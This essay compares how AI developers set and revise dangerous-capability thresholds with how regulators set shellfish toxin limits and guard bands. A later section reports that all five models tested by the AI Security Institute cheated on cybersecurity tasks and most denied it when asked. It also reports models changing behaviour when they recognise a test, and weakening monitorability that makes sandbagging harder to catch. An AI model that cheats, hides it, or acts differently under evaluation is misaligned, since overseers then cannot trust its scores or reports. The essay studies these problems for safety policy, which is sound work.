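Anthropic began using its stronger biological safeguards before it was sure it needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company's existing model did not require them but that it expected future models might. Anthropic released its next model, Claude Opus 4, with the safeguards in place. Hong and colleagues' participants had access to Opus 4 a month later. Their trial was too small to establish that Anthropic acted too soon, although the result might suggest it. Precautions are also supposed to be taken before a danger is proven.

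Anthropic has since treated its most capable models as having crossed the lower threshold, without claiming to be certain. For Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the results of three kinds of automated test:

- **Long virology tasks:** the model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two tasks that involve planning how to acquire a pathogen. Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable.
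- **Virology questions with images:** it scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for human experts.
- **Evading DNA screening:** it met all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten. Even the lower level of concern required all ten.

The expert average at least has a clear meaning, whereas the 0.80 cut-off is a round number, and Anthropic gives no calculation connecting it to a level of harm. Anthropic also plans to retire the DNA test because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work in a living cell. These problems matter little for the lower threshold, since the safeguards are already in place and Anthropic would keep them anyway.

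Anthropic still has to judge whether new models cross the higher threshold. In June, it judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It reached the same conclusion about Opus 5 in July and Mythos 5.1 in September.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic relied heavily on people who had worked with the model. Experts in biology and chemistry used it to develop attack scenarios and rated its help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook) to 4 (insights like those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, a third gave it 0, and nobody gave it 4. Anthropic concluded that the model had few original ideas, had poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

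Another exercise pointed less clearly in that direction. Five teams, each a biologist paired with someone skilled in using AI, had 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the teams included plant disease specialists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. If a model lets a general biologist do nearly as well as a specialist, it is already replacing some scarce expertise. But plant disease specialists are much easier to find than the few hundred world-leading weapons experts, so Anthropic's conclusion is defensible.

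Outside critics have mostly objected to how Anthropic decides. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, pointed out that most of the finding depends on these human exercises. The newest automated test for the higher threshold was from May.

In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. No team's plan had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but the graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the decision but asked what higher number would have changed it. A mussel grower knows before the test that 80 means closure, but nobody outside Anthropic can say whether a feasibility score of 5 or an estimate of 30 working days would have changed the decision.

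### Why the thresholds keep changing

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, was more mechanical. It specified evaluations in advance and required a sixfold buffer in scale between the model under test and one that might be dangerous. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the specified evaluations with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. It explained that its best tests were changing too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It also dropped the buffer because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to support a precise figure. Anthropic admitted that in one domain it had not designed its tests to establish the buffer.

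The first reason is stronger, because a fixed test can become useless within months if every new model passes it. But uncertainty is the usual reason for having a safety factor, and EFSA's factor of three was also a matter of judgement. Because EFSA published it, anyone who prefers ten can redo the calculation with that number. After 2024, Anthropic still had to judge when a model was too close to a threshold, but it no longer had to express that judgement as a number.

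In the same revision, Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, because it had concluded that the level it had chosen did not call for them. In 2025, OpenAI reduced its threshold levels to two and moved political persuasion out of the framework, to be handled through its usage rules. OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to the Critical level, as the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out, so reaching that level would not have triggered a defined action.

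The AI research threshold has been the hardest to define. In March 2025 Anthropic split it into two levels, the lower being the ability to automate entry-level research work. In February 2026 it reported that ruling out even the lower level for a new model required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it published a completely rewritten policy, which also dropped some earlier commitments to pause. In April it clarified that "doubling" referred to progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity. In May it reworded the higher biology threshold to match more closely the threat it was worried about.

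In July Anthropic returned to AI research to settle a harder case, in which AI does much of the research but progress is no faster than before because other sources of progress have slowed down. It decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement and progress in this case might well continue at the same pace. The reasoning is coherent, but it means a company could hand over a large part of its research to AI without crossing the threshold.

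Four months later, people disagreed about whether Mythos 5.2 had crossed the threshold. METR (2026), after testing an early version of the model, was uncertain but thought it unlikely that it could fully automate AI research. The remaining question was whether the pace of research had doubled. Mowshowitz rejected Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, citing a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research at the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, a range that includes the threshold of 2. Even a numerical threshold can fail to settle whether a model has crossed it if nobody can measure the quantity precisely enough.

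Frequent revision is understandable in such a young field. The July change also does not look like a way of avoiding the threshold, since Anthropic said in its November securities filing that the company had met the threshold, though it did not think Mythos 5.2 had. But the same company writes the threshold, decides when to change it, and judges whether its own models have crossed it. The EU, by contrast, loosened its yessotoxin limit only after a separate agency had published the calculation.

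### From a harm to a test score

A developer could choose its threshold the way EFSA derived a shellfish limit, by starting with the harm and writing down every assumption used to reach a number. The following example and its figures are invented.

A developer is worried about an engineered outbreak that kills a million people. It assumes that ten groups a year would try to cause one and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. That gives an expected toll of 100 deaths a year. The developer decides that the most its model could be allowed to add is 300, then divides by three because its assumptions may be wrong, which leaves 100. The model must therefore not raise the groups' chance of success by more than this factor:

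1 + 100 ÷ (10 × 0.00001 × 1,000,000) = 2

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. The permitted factor falls to 1.1 if each group's chance without AI is 1 in 10,000, and rises to 11 if it is 1 in a million. By comparison, the choice of portion size changed the 2004 expert group's shellfish limits by a factor of about four.

The calculation lets others check a developer's assumptions about attackers and their chances of success, which the developer has to make even if it skips the calculation. The final number is still imprecise, because there is no series of AI-assisted outbreaks to work from, and nobody should defend it to within a factor of ten.

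More evidence is also available than the objection suggests. A threat model breaks an attack into steps, and researchers can study some of them separately, as Hong and colleagues did with laboratory work. Records of attempted misuse also provide some evidence of how many people try, though not of how many would succeed. For example, the broadcaster WDBO reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had found users attempting research that could have led to biological weapons.

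Developers can ask experts about the steps that nobody can test, but the experts' record so far is mixed. Before the novice trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the central tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, so the experts overestimated how many people would succeed. They probably also overestimated how much AI would help, although the trial was too small to rule out the doubling they expected. Developers can use trials like this one to learn which experts forecast accurately before relying on them for questions that no trial can answer.

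Food regulators had no cases of human poisoning to work from either when they set the limit for yessotoxins. They could correct the limit later because they knew what evidence it was based on.

The developer in the example still needs a way to tell whether a model doubles the groups' chances. Even the novice trial, the largest of its kind, could not have settled that, because its confidence interval included 2. A developer also could not run an eight-week trial for every new model, so it needs a quicker test. The 80-microgram shellfish limit depended heavily on what the mouse test could measure, and few people who apply it today would know that. A developer should therefore record which parts of its threshold are based on the harm and which are based on what its test can measure.

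Suppose the developer writes a test of 200 tasks in planning and troubleshooting laboratory work. It asks a panel of biologists what score would mean that a model doubles a novice group's chance of success. Their answers range from 35% to 65%, and the developer settles on 50%, or 100 tasks solved. The developer should record that 50% is a round number from the middle of a wide range. It should also record that the test uses only written tasks because a computer can grade them cheaply, although much of the difficulty in a real laboratory is in handling the cells.

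For the rest of the example, the capability threshold is solving 50% of the 200 tasks. This is a simplification because, as the Mythos decisions show, real developers combine many tests with expert ratings and their own judgement rather than relying on a single score.

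## Acting on an imprecise toxin test

An inspector can only estimate the toxin in a bay's mussels from a test. Mussels that test at 77 micrograms per 100 grams may contain 90, which is over the limit of 80. An authority that adopts a limit therefore also needs a rule for readings close to it.

### How the mouse test produces a number

The official procedure, which Prakash and colleagues reproduce, runs as follows:

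1. The analyst minces the shellfish, mixes 100 grams of meat with 100 millilitres of dilute hydrochloric acid and boils the mixture gently for five minutes.
2. Once it has cooled, the analyst adjusts the acidity and tops the mixture up to 200 millilitres.
3. The analyst injects one millilitre into the abdomen of each mouse and times it until its last gasping breath.
4. If the mice die in less than five minutes, the analyst dilutes the extract until they take between five and seven, the range in which the time best reveals the dose.
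5. The analyst converts the median time into mouse units, then multiplies by any dilution, by 200, and by the number of micrograms in one mouse unit.

The Ottawa laboratory used six mice for each sample that contained poison. It took the median because an average can't be calculated when some mice survive.

Suppose the median time is five and a half minutes, or 330 seconds. The dose formula gives:

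log₁₀(dose) = 145 ÷ 330 − 0.2 = 0.24, so the dose is about 1.74 mouse units

1.74 × 200 × 0.22 = 77 micrograms per 100 grams

The reading is sensitive to small differences in how long the mice take to die. If they had died a minute sooner, the result would have been 95, and if they had died a minute later, it would have been 65.

### Sources of error

Prakash and colleagues put the test's general accuracy at about ±20%. Mice from the same colony can respond very differently to the same dose, and their sex, age and weight have some effect. The Ottawa tests used only females, which are slightly more sensitive, and analysts can correct for weight.

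Injections can also miss the abdominal cavity. In a 1968 experiment, researchers injected 150 mice with a substance that shows up on X-rays and found that some or all of it had missed in 21 of them, or 14%. A mouse that receives only part of its dose takes longer to die, which makes the shellfish look safer. The median gives some protection, since one or two bad injections out of six barely move it. But if each injection has a 14% chance of missing, three or more of the six will miss in about one test in 25.

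Laboratories also have to check how sensitive their mice are, usually once a week, by injecting a known amount of purified poison. This kind of calibration allowed Ottawa to keep reporting in micrograms after it changed its strain of mouse in 1966. But the procedure allows a drift of up to 20% before the laboratory must adopt a new conversion factor, so every reading could be too low by nearly that much for weeks.

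Some errors arise before the mouse test. Living shellfish often test twice as toxic after three days' storage in air, an error that at least makes people more cautious. Nobody had explained the increase by 1971.

The most worrying error makes readings too low. When shellfish contain around 80 micrograms, the test may understate the toxin by as much as 60%, so mussels with a true level of 200 could give a reading of 80. Prakash and colleagues attribute this partly to salt in the extract, which delays the mice's deaths. A salt concentration of 1% is enough to halve the reading. Analysts dilute the extract from very toxic shellfish, which also dilutes the salt, so high readings are close to the truth. They inject extracts near the limit at or close to full strength, so the test is least reliable at the levels where officials most need an accurate reading.

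Investigators used the same test to measure the shellfish that poisoned people, so some of the harmful doses on record may be too low by the same proportion. But many of those shellfish were far above the limit, and analysts would have diluted their extracts and got nearly accurate readings. The 60% is a worst case, however, and Prakash and colleagues do not give a typical figure.

### What a reading of 77 means

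Prakash and colleagues work through an example in which five of six mice die, after an average of five and a half minutes. To measure how much individual death times vary, they had injected 120 mice with each of 18 extracts. The standard deviation was between 50 and 65 seconds, and they use 65 to be cautious. With five mice, that gives a 95% confidence interval of 57 seconds on either side of the average. The reading is 77 micrograms, with an interval from 65 to 94.

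The sample passes, because 77 is below 80. The chance that the shellfish are really over the limit can be estimated with two assumptions. One is that the errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps are equal percentages. The other is a flat prior, which means that before the test no true level on that scale was more likely than any other. An interval from 65 to 94 then corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.094, and the limit lies this far above the reading:

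ln(80 ÷ 77) ÷ 0.094 = 0.41 standard deviations

The chance that the true value is higher than that is 34%, or about one in three.

Officials usually have information that a flat prior leaves out. The true chance is lower if the bay has had no detectable toxin for months, and higher if last week's reading was 50 and a bloom is growing.

A one-in-three chance of being over the limit is also less alarming than it sounds, because mussels at 82 are hardly more dangerous than mussels at 78. On the same assumptions, the true level has only about a 0.3% chance of being above 100. Random variation between mice is therefore unlikely to hide a serious excess, but the salt error could. Using more mice would not reduce the salt error, because the salt affects all of them.

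Using more mice reduces the random error, but slowly. Going from three mice to twelve halves the width of the confidence interval. To be 95% confident that shellfish with an average death time of five and a half minutes contained less than 80 micrograms of toxin per 100 grams, a laboratory would need about 55 mice. Ottawa used 10 or 20 for especially important samples. It is cheaper to change the reading at which officials act.

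### Guard bands

A guard band is a gap between the limit and the reading that triggers action, which allows for test error. It can lie on either side of the limit, depending on which mistake an authority most wants to avoid.

An authority can close an area unless the test shows that the shellfish are safe, or close it only when the test shows that they are over the limit. If it wants 95% confidence and the test has the error in the example above, it must close at any reading over about 68 under the first rule, but wait for a reading of about 93 under the second. At a reading between those two figures, such as 77, the area would be closed under the first rule and open under the second.

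The cautious rule suits food safety because closing a harvest unnecessarily is less harmful than selling toxic shellfish. The other rule is better for punishment than for prevention, since a grower facing a fine for mussels that tested at 82 can fairly argue that they may have been legal.

The rules also give growers different incentives. Under the cautious rule, a better test narrows the guard band and lets growers harvest on more days, so they have a reason to pay for one. Under the other rule, a worse test keeps more areas open. A drawback of the cautious rule is that an authority that closes areas at 68 in practice enforces a stricter limit than the one in its regulations.

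The basic US rule has no guard band. The Interstate Shellfish Sanitation Conference (ISSC) is the body in which states, federal agencies and the industry agree the national programme's rules. Its *Biotoxin Workshop Report* (2017) shows that a state compares the reading directly with the limit and must close an area when the concentration "equals or exceeds" 80 micrograms, so a reading of 77 passes.

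States can be stricter. Massachusetts told the 2017 workshop that it closes areas when toxin levels are approaching the limit, so that it rarely has to recall shellfish. That amounts to an informal guard band, though the state gave no number for it. Neighbouring New Hampshire based its closures on readings above 80. The programme's guidance recommends an adequate margin of safety because toxin levels can change rapidly. Closing early gives a state some protection against both these changes and the test's imprecision.

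The European rule is less explicit. *Evaluation of the shucking of certain species of scallops* (Schrenk, Bignami and colleagues, 2021) quotes the EU regulation, which bars shellfish from containing more than 800 micrograms of paralytic toxins per kilogram. A result of exactly 800 is therefore legal in the EU, while the equivalent reading of 80 closes an area in the United States. But the clause does not specify whether an inspector should first add or subtract an allowance for test error. The United Kingdom has the same limit, which by itself also leaves that question open.

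The limit's safety margin can absorb errors in the test if the helping is small, but not if it is large. The US guidance puts the dose that causes symptoms in susceptible people at 200 to 600 micrograms, and a 400-gram helping at the limit already contains a dose in that range.

### The Georges Bank protocol

The clearest official guard band in the US programme applies to Georges Bank, a large fishing ground off New England. The National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS) closed the area to fishing for surfclams and ocean quahogs, another kind of clam, in 1989 because of paralytic toxins. Regular sampling so far offshore is difficult, so the closure lasted for decades. From 2008, NMFS gave some vessels research permits for the area, and NMFS (2012) reports that their clams tested well below the toxin limit. The programme adopted a testing protocol in 2011, and in 2012 NMFS reopened part of the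 area to vessels that follow it.

*Example of Protocol for Onboard Screening and Dockside Testing for PSP*, part of NSSP's guidance, describes two rounds of tests. Before harvesting, a trained crew member collects at least five samples, each of at least 12 clams from a separate tow of the gear. The crew may harvest only if all five pass. Under the rules ISSC set out in 2017, a sample fails if a quantitative test finds more than 44 micrograms of toxin per 100 grams, or if a positive-or-negative test with a detection limit of 40 is positive.

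When the vessel returns, an authorised sampler takes at least seven more random samples from each lot, each of at least 12 clams. A lot comes from an area of no more than three square miles. The processor may start work on the clams but cannot release them until the results arrive. If any of these samples reaches 80, the harvester must normally pay to have the whole lot discarded or destroyed.

The gap between 44 and 80 is wide enough that, if the onboard test had the same random error as the mouse test in the example above, clams at 80 would almost never read as low as 44. The gap would not fully cover the salt error, since clams at 110 would read 44 if the result were 60% too low. But crews use other kinds of test, which have their own errors. The figure of 44 is also the smallest amount detectable with Ottawa's mice after 1966, so it may reflect the limit of a test rather than a calculation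 of how wide the gap should be.

The dockside rule has no gap below 80, but requiring seven passes has a similar effect. The table applies the error from the mouse example to lots with different true levels. It assumes that the seven errors are independent and that all clams in a lot are equally toxic.

| True level, µg per 100 g | Chance that one sample passes | Chance that all seven pass |
|---|---|---|
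| 60 | 99.9% | 99% |
| 70 | 92% | 57% |
| 77 | 66% | 5% |
| 80 | 50% | 0.8% |
| 90 | 11% | Almost none |

A legal lot at 77 would fail about 19 times in 20. The rule works almost as if the limit were around 70, although the regulations set it at 80. An error that affected all seven samples equally, such as one from a badly calibrated test, would weaken this protection.

The onboard tests also protect the harvester's money. Under the table's assumptions, a captain who loaded a lot with a true level of 70 would have about a 43% chance of losing it at the dock. A strict rule prevents little harvesting on Georges Bank, where the clams in the research programme were well below the limit. On a coast where mussels often test between 50 and 70, the same guard band would stop the harvest for much of the season.

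In September, FDA (2023) asked NMFS to reopen the rest of the closed area. Under the plan, access would be controlled, with screening before harvest and tests on every lot. In October, NMFS (2023) told the two regional fishery councils concerned that it expected to publish a final rule in the summer of 2024. It is unclear whether it did. If so, harvesters need a toxin management plan that includes both kinds of test. If not, the older protocol still governs the part that reopened in 2012, and the rest remains closed.

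### Differences between animals

Even a perfect test would measure only the shellfish in the sample. Animals from the same bed can contain very different amounts of toxin, so the ones tested may not be typical.

Schrenk and colleagues, an EFSA panel, used measurements of okadaic acid in individual scallops from four contaminated areas in France to estimate how many scallops a sample needs. The EU limit is 160 micrograms per kilogram. If the true average in an area was below 110 or above 210, a pooled sample of 10 scallops would put the area on the correct side of the limit 95% of the time. If the average was between 140 and 180, the sample would need more than 30 scallops for the same accuracy. The exact numbers may not apply elsewhere, because they depend on how much toxin levels vary between scallops and are based on only four areas.

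Near the limit, an authority may do better to spend its money on collecting more animals than on buying a more precise instrument, which would not reduce this error. A laboratory that measures the toxin in 10 scallops to within 1% learns little more about the bed than it would from a less precise measurement of the same 10.

Pooling creates another problem, because a pooled sample gives only the average toxin level, and some scallops in the lot can be more toxic than that. Schrenk and colleagues point out that as few as three or four scallops at the limit can contain more okadaic acid or azaspiracid than the acute reference dose. Someone who eats four scallops from a lot that passed could, by chance, get four of the most toxic ones.

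The panel also considered scallops that are sold after processing. Processors often remove most of the soft tissue and sell only the muscle and the gonad (the roe). Most of the toxin is usually in the discarded parts, so a scallop that is over the limit when whole may still yield legal food. But in some of the scallops, the gonad was about as toxic as the whole animal. The panel calculated that whole king scallops should contain no more than 256 micrograms of okadaic acid per kilogram if the gonads are to be under 160 with 99% certainty. That is a guard band with a published level of confidence, which the basic US rule and the Massachusetts practice both lack. However, the panel's figure was scientific advice, not a regulation.

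### From mice to chemistry

In 1971 Prakash and colleagues saw no sign that a chemical test would soon replace the mouse test. The one available was slow, complicated and generally less sensitive. By 2009 chemical methods were much better. EFSA reported that the approved one could measure individual paralytic toxins at 10 to 80 micrograms per kilogram, far below what the mouse test could detect.

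The US programme approved a chemical method for paralytic toxins in the same year, according to *Marine Biotoxin Control* (Stryker, 2019), an Alaskan official's proposal to update the programme's explanatory text. Laboratories were slow to switch. Eight states told the 2017 workshop which test they used for paralytic toxins when reopening an area. All eight used mice, and only Maine also used the chemical method. Maine said the chemical method gave earlier warning because it can track rising toxin from lower levels.

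When a laboratory changes its method and the limit stays the same, the limit can become stricter or looser in practice. Salt in the extract can lower the mouse test's reading by delaying the mouse's death, but it can't affect a chemical test in this way. If the mouse test does read up to 60% too low near the limit, some mussels that used to read 80 could read as much as 200 by chemistry. Areas that would have stayed open would then close, even though no official had decided to tighten the limit.

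The strongest evidence that test errors let over-limit shellfish go on sale concerns okadaic acid. The mouse test had only a 40% chance of detecting okadaic acid at the EU limit of 160 micrograms per kilogram. EFSA found that, among samples that complied with the rules and could therefore have been sold, the most toxic 5% contained at least 240 micrograms per kilogram, one and a half times the limit. It attributed this to false negatives from the mouse test, which meant that inspectors had been enforcing a looser limit than the one in the regulation.

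The mouse test also raises false alarms. Yessotoxins at legal levels can kill mice in the test for okadaic acid, and so can some fatty acids. With paralytic toxins, boiling the sample in acid may turn weak toxins into stronger ones, so the mice react to poison that was not in the shellfish. In these cases, replacing the mouse test with a chemical test would effectively loosen the limit.

To work out saxitoxin equivalents, a chemist multiplies the amount of each toxin by a toxicity equivalency factor, its strength relative to saxitoxin. EFSA's factors include 1 for saxitoxin, 0.4 for gonyautoxin-2 and 0.1 for gonyautoxin-5. Suppose a kilogram of mussels contains 300, 400 and 1,000 micrograms of these:

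(300 × 1) + (400 × 0.4) + (1,000 × 0.1) = 560 micrograms of saxitoxin equivalents

The mussels pass because the limit is 800. But if boiling in acid turned half of the gonyautoxin-5 into a toxin as strong as saxitoxin, the total would be about 1,010 and the same mussels would fail a mouse test.

The chemical result is only as accurate as its factors. EFSA based them on injections into mice, because there was too little data on animals that had swallowed the toxins. If a factor is wrong, every laboratory that uses it will make the same mistake, however precise its instruments.

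Chemical tests also detect only the toxins that the laboratory looks for. Stryker counts 57 known relatives of saxitoxin, and laboratories typically measure about 12 of them in addition to saxitoxin itself. Many of the others may be rare or weak. But a mouse reacts to any paralytic toxin in the extract, including one that nobody has identified, and an authority that stops using mice entirely loses that protection.

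Because of these differences, 80 micrograms measured with mice and 80 measured by chemistry can be different amounts of poison. That doesn't justify keeping a test that missed okadaic acid at the limit more than half the time. Before switching, an authority could run both tests on the same few hundred samples and count how many pass one test and fail the other. It could then decide openly whether to keep the limit or change it along with the method.

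## Acting on an imprecise capability evaluation

Suppose a model solves 90 of the 200 tasks in the running example. Its score of 45% is below the capability threshold of 50%, but its true ability may not be. Similarly, an official who measures a toxin level of 77 in mussels can't be sure that the true level is below the limit.

The score can mislead in three ways. Chance may have raised or lowered the model's score on these particular tasks. The tasks may be a poor guide to what someone could do with the model in a real laboratory. And the testers may have got less out of the model than a skilled user would.

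### Chance

The 200 tasks are a sample of all the laboratory problems the developer could have written. A model that would solve half of that larger set will seldom solve exactly 100 of these. If the tasks are independent, the standard error of a score x on n tasks is:

√(x(1 − x) ÷ n)

A score of 50% on 200 tasks has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 57%. Halving the width of that interval takes four times as many tasks. With only ten tasks, the interval would run from about 19% to 81%.

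Assuming that the tasks are independent probably understates the standard error. Suppose the developer wrote the tasks in 20 groups of ten, each built around one technique. A model that can't use a technique may fail the whole group. If every task in a group always had the same result, the test would be only as precise as one with 20 independent tasks, and the standard error would be 11 points.

Models also give varying answers to the same question. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from an industry body, recommends wording each question in several ways to check that the score doesn't depend on the phrasing. Repetition reduces this noise, but it doesn't add to the developer's 200 tasks.

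### The gap between the test and the harm

Evidence from biology suggests that this gap can be large. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* relays a finding by the British government's AI testing body that models' knowledge of biology and chemistry is well beyond PhD level. Yet Hong and colleagues' trial did not show that mid-2025 models made novices more successful in the laboratory, though it was too small to rule out a real benefit. Anyone judging the models by their knowledge alone would probably have expected a clearer result.

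In February 2026, Anthropic reported that neither kind of evidence had settled how risky its models were. The models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic had also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. The company called this a "zone of ambiguity" and admitted that its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

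In the running example, the biologists' answers show this gap. They ranged 15 points on either side of the threshold, about twice the margin for chance, and writing more tasks of the same kind won't narrow that range.

A developer can reduce the uncertainty with tests that measure more directly whether a model could help someone cause harm. The Frontier Model Forum describes bottleneck assessments, which test for a specific skill that experts think attackers lack, and threat simulations, in which people work through a large part of an attack with and without the model. Both provide better evidence than a quick automated test, but they take longer and need more people.

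Some errors make a model look more dangerous than it is. Its training data may have included the test questions, or it may cheat. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked. A model that gets the answer through a flaw in the test hasn't shown the skill the testers wanted to measure, although in cybersecurity, finding the flaw is some evidence of skill.

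### The elicitation shortfall

Testers usually have a few weeks with a model, whereas its users have months or years. Users also build scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and check its own work. techUK reports that the AI Security Institute considers scaffolding a key factor in advancing the capability frontier. Testers can also underestimate a model's ability if they count its refusal to answer a dangerous question as a failure.

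Google DeepMind tries to test its models with suitable scaffolding and computing power, so that it also assesses the systems people are likely to build with them. It concedes that others may put "significantly more effort" into drawing out a model's capabilities than it does. It doesn't expect any outside group to do so for AI research, so it may also use its own rate of progress in that area as evidence. Other developers have paid the problem less attention. In March 2025, METR found that seven of the twelve published policies stated an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities in testing.

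None of this gives a figure for the shortfall, but some arithmetic shows how much it could depend on computing power alone. A user can spend more of it by letting the model try each task several times. Suppose a model has a 39% chance of solving each task on any one attempt. With two independent attempts, its chance of solving a task at least once is:

1 − 0.61² = 63%

At the other extreme, the model might always solve the same 78 tasks and never the other 122. It would also score 39%, but it would not solve any more tasks with extra attempts. Real models fall somewhere between, and a developer can find out where by running every task several times.

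Extra attempts help only if the user can tell which one worked. Someone trying to break into a computer usually knows at once whether an attempt worked, while someone following a laboratory protocol may not know for weeks. The same number of attempts therefore probably helps less in biology.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the company's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of its behaviour, Anthropic's reviewing system judged that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. In June, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models' awareness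 of tests had risen from almost none to nearly the American level within months.

These figures measure how often models recognise a test, but a developer also needs to know how much recognising it changes the result. In cheema's view, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction.

Whether models behave better or worse in tests than in real use is not obvious. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but stating the test's purpose did, with the correct purpose and an incorrect one shifting the results substantially in opposite directions. By contrast, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*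 (peralice, 2026) found that one model cheated in about a third of runs normally and in fewer than a tenth when the prompt mentioned a test. It describes these results, which came from a quick experiment, as very tentative.

Both studies show that a model's results can change a good deal while its abilities stay the same. They measured behaviour, so neither shows that a model has hidden a dangerous skill.

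Models that underperform may also be getting harder to catch. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so testers have less to read when a score looks suspiciously low. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

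### Calculating an alert threshold

The developer in the running example decides to treat a score as clear only if the model would probably still be under 50% after allowing for chance and for elicitation. It assumes that skilled users could add five percentage points to its testers' score. A score x is then clear only if:

x + 1.645√(x(1 − x) ÷ 200) + 0.05 < 0.50

The middle term allows for chance. The factor 1.645 gives 95% confidence in one direction, which is enough because the developer is only worried that the true value is higher than the measured one.

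For a model that solves 78 tasks, the sum is 0.39 + 0.057 + 0.05 = 0.497, which is below the action threshold. Solving one more task would raise the sum to 0.502, which exceeds it. The alert threshold, the lower score that calls for closer testing or preparation, is therefore about 39%. The model that solved 90 tasks is well above the alert threshold.

The five-point shortfall is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. The table gives the alert threshold for other shortfalls and numbers of tasks.

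| Tasks | No shortfall | 5 points | 10 points | 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 34% | 29% | 21% |
| 200 | 44% | 39% | 34% | 25% |
| 800 | 47% | 42% | 37% | 27% |
| Unlimited | 50% | 45% | 40% | 30% |

Adding 600 tasks raises the alert threshold from 39% to 42%. With unlimited tasks, it still can't exceed 45% while the assumed shortfall is five points. Poor elicitation lowers the score on the whole test, much as salt in the extract affects every mouse, so a larger sample only estimates a number that is too low more precisely. Once a test has a few hundred tasks, a developer would probably do better to spend its money on elicitation than on more tasks.

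The formula doesn't account for the gap between the test and the harm. The developer dealt with that gap when it chose 50% from the middle of the biologists' answers. If it had used the most cautious answer, 35%, the alert threshold would be 25%. That choice would change the threshold more than any realistic increase in the number of tasks. The formula also doesn't account for growth in capability before the next test.

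### Acting without proof

Anthropic made its best-known decision under this kind of uncertainty in May 2025. Its policy at the time allowed it to release a model with ordinary safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had met that condition, although it had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons.

Anthropic found that the next model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better on some of those tasks. Some of the outside experts who tried to get dangerous help from it reported that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold but could not rule this out, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards. It did not see the same problem with Claude Sonnet 4, which was a smaller improvement on the earlier model.

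Anthropic had already begun preparing these safeguards, partly because it expected to need practice running them. That preparation probably made the decision much easier. A company with nothing ready would have had to choose between delaying its best model and persuading itself that the evidence was weak.

Other rules require positive evidence of danger. In the policy that METR quotes, Amazon promises to apply safeguards "when evaluations demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold. Amazon doesn't define "demonstrate" and could interpret it cautiously. But if it means 95% confidence, with no allowance for elicitation, the developer in the running example would act only if the model solved at least 112 tasks, or 56%. A model that solved 79 to 111 tasks would trigger action under the cautious rule but not under this reading of Amazon's.

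The case for requiring proof is that it constrains the developer's critics as well as the developer. Nobody can completely rule out a hidden ability, so a strict reading of "could not rule out" would restrict every model. The running example avoids this by fixing the confidence level and the assumed shortfall in advance. Anthropic had no such figures and relied on its own judgement of how much doubt was too much.

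A cautious rule also does little to persuade others. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it convince governments and other companies to act, but found that its own uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action. Doubt was enough reason for Anthropic to restrict its own model, but governments and rival companies wanted stronger evidence before accepting new restrictions.

Anthropic has not always treated uncertainty the same way. In the documentation for Mythos 5.2, as Zinner quotes it, the company judged that the model had not met the AI research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". By the standard it applied to Opus 4, that uncertainty might have triggered the safeguards. Anthropic declared the threshold met a day later, but for other reasons.

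### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds mainly to allow for growth in a model's capabilities between full assessments. Reaching a threshold signals that the model may reach a critical capability level before the next assessment. The thresholds can draw on test results, expert opinion and other information. If progress is so fast that the safety buffer no longer seems adequate, the company may test more often or adjust the alert threshold. It gives no number for the buffer.

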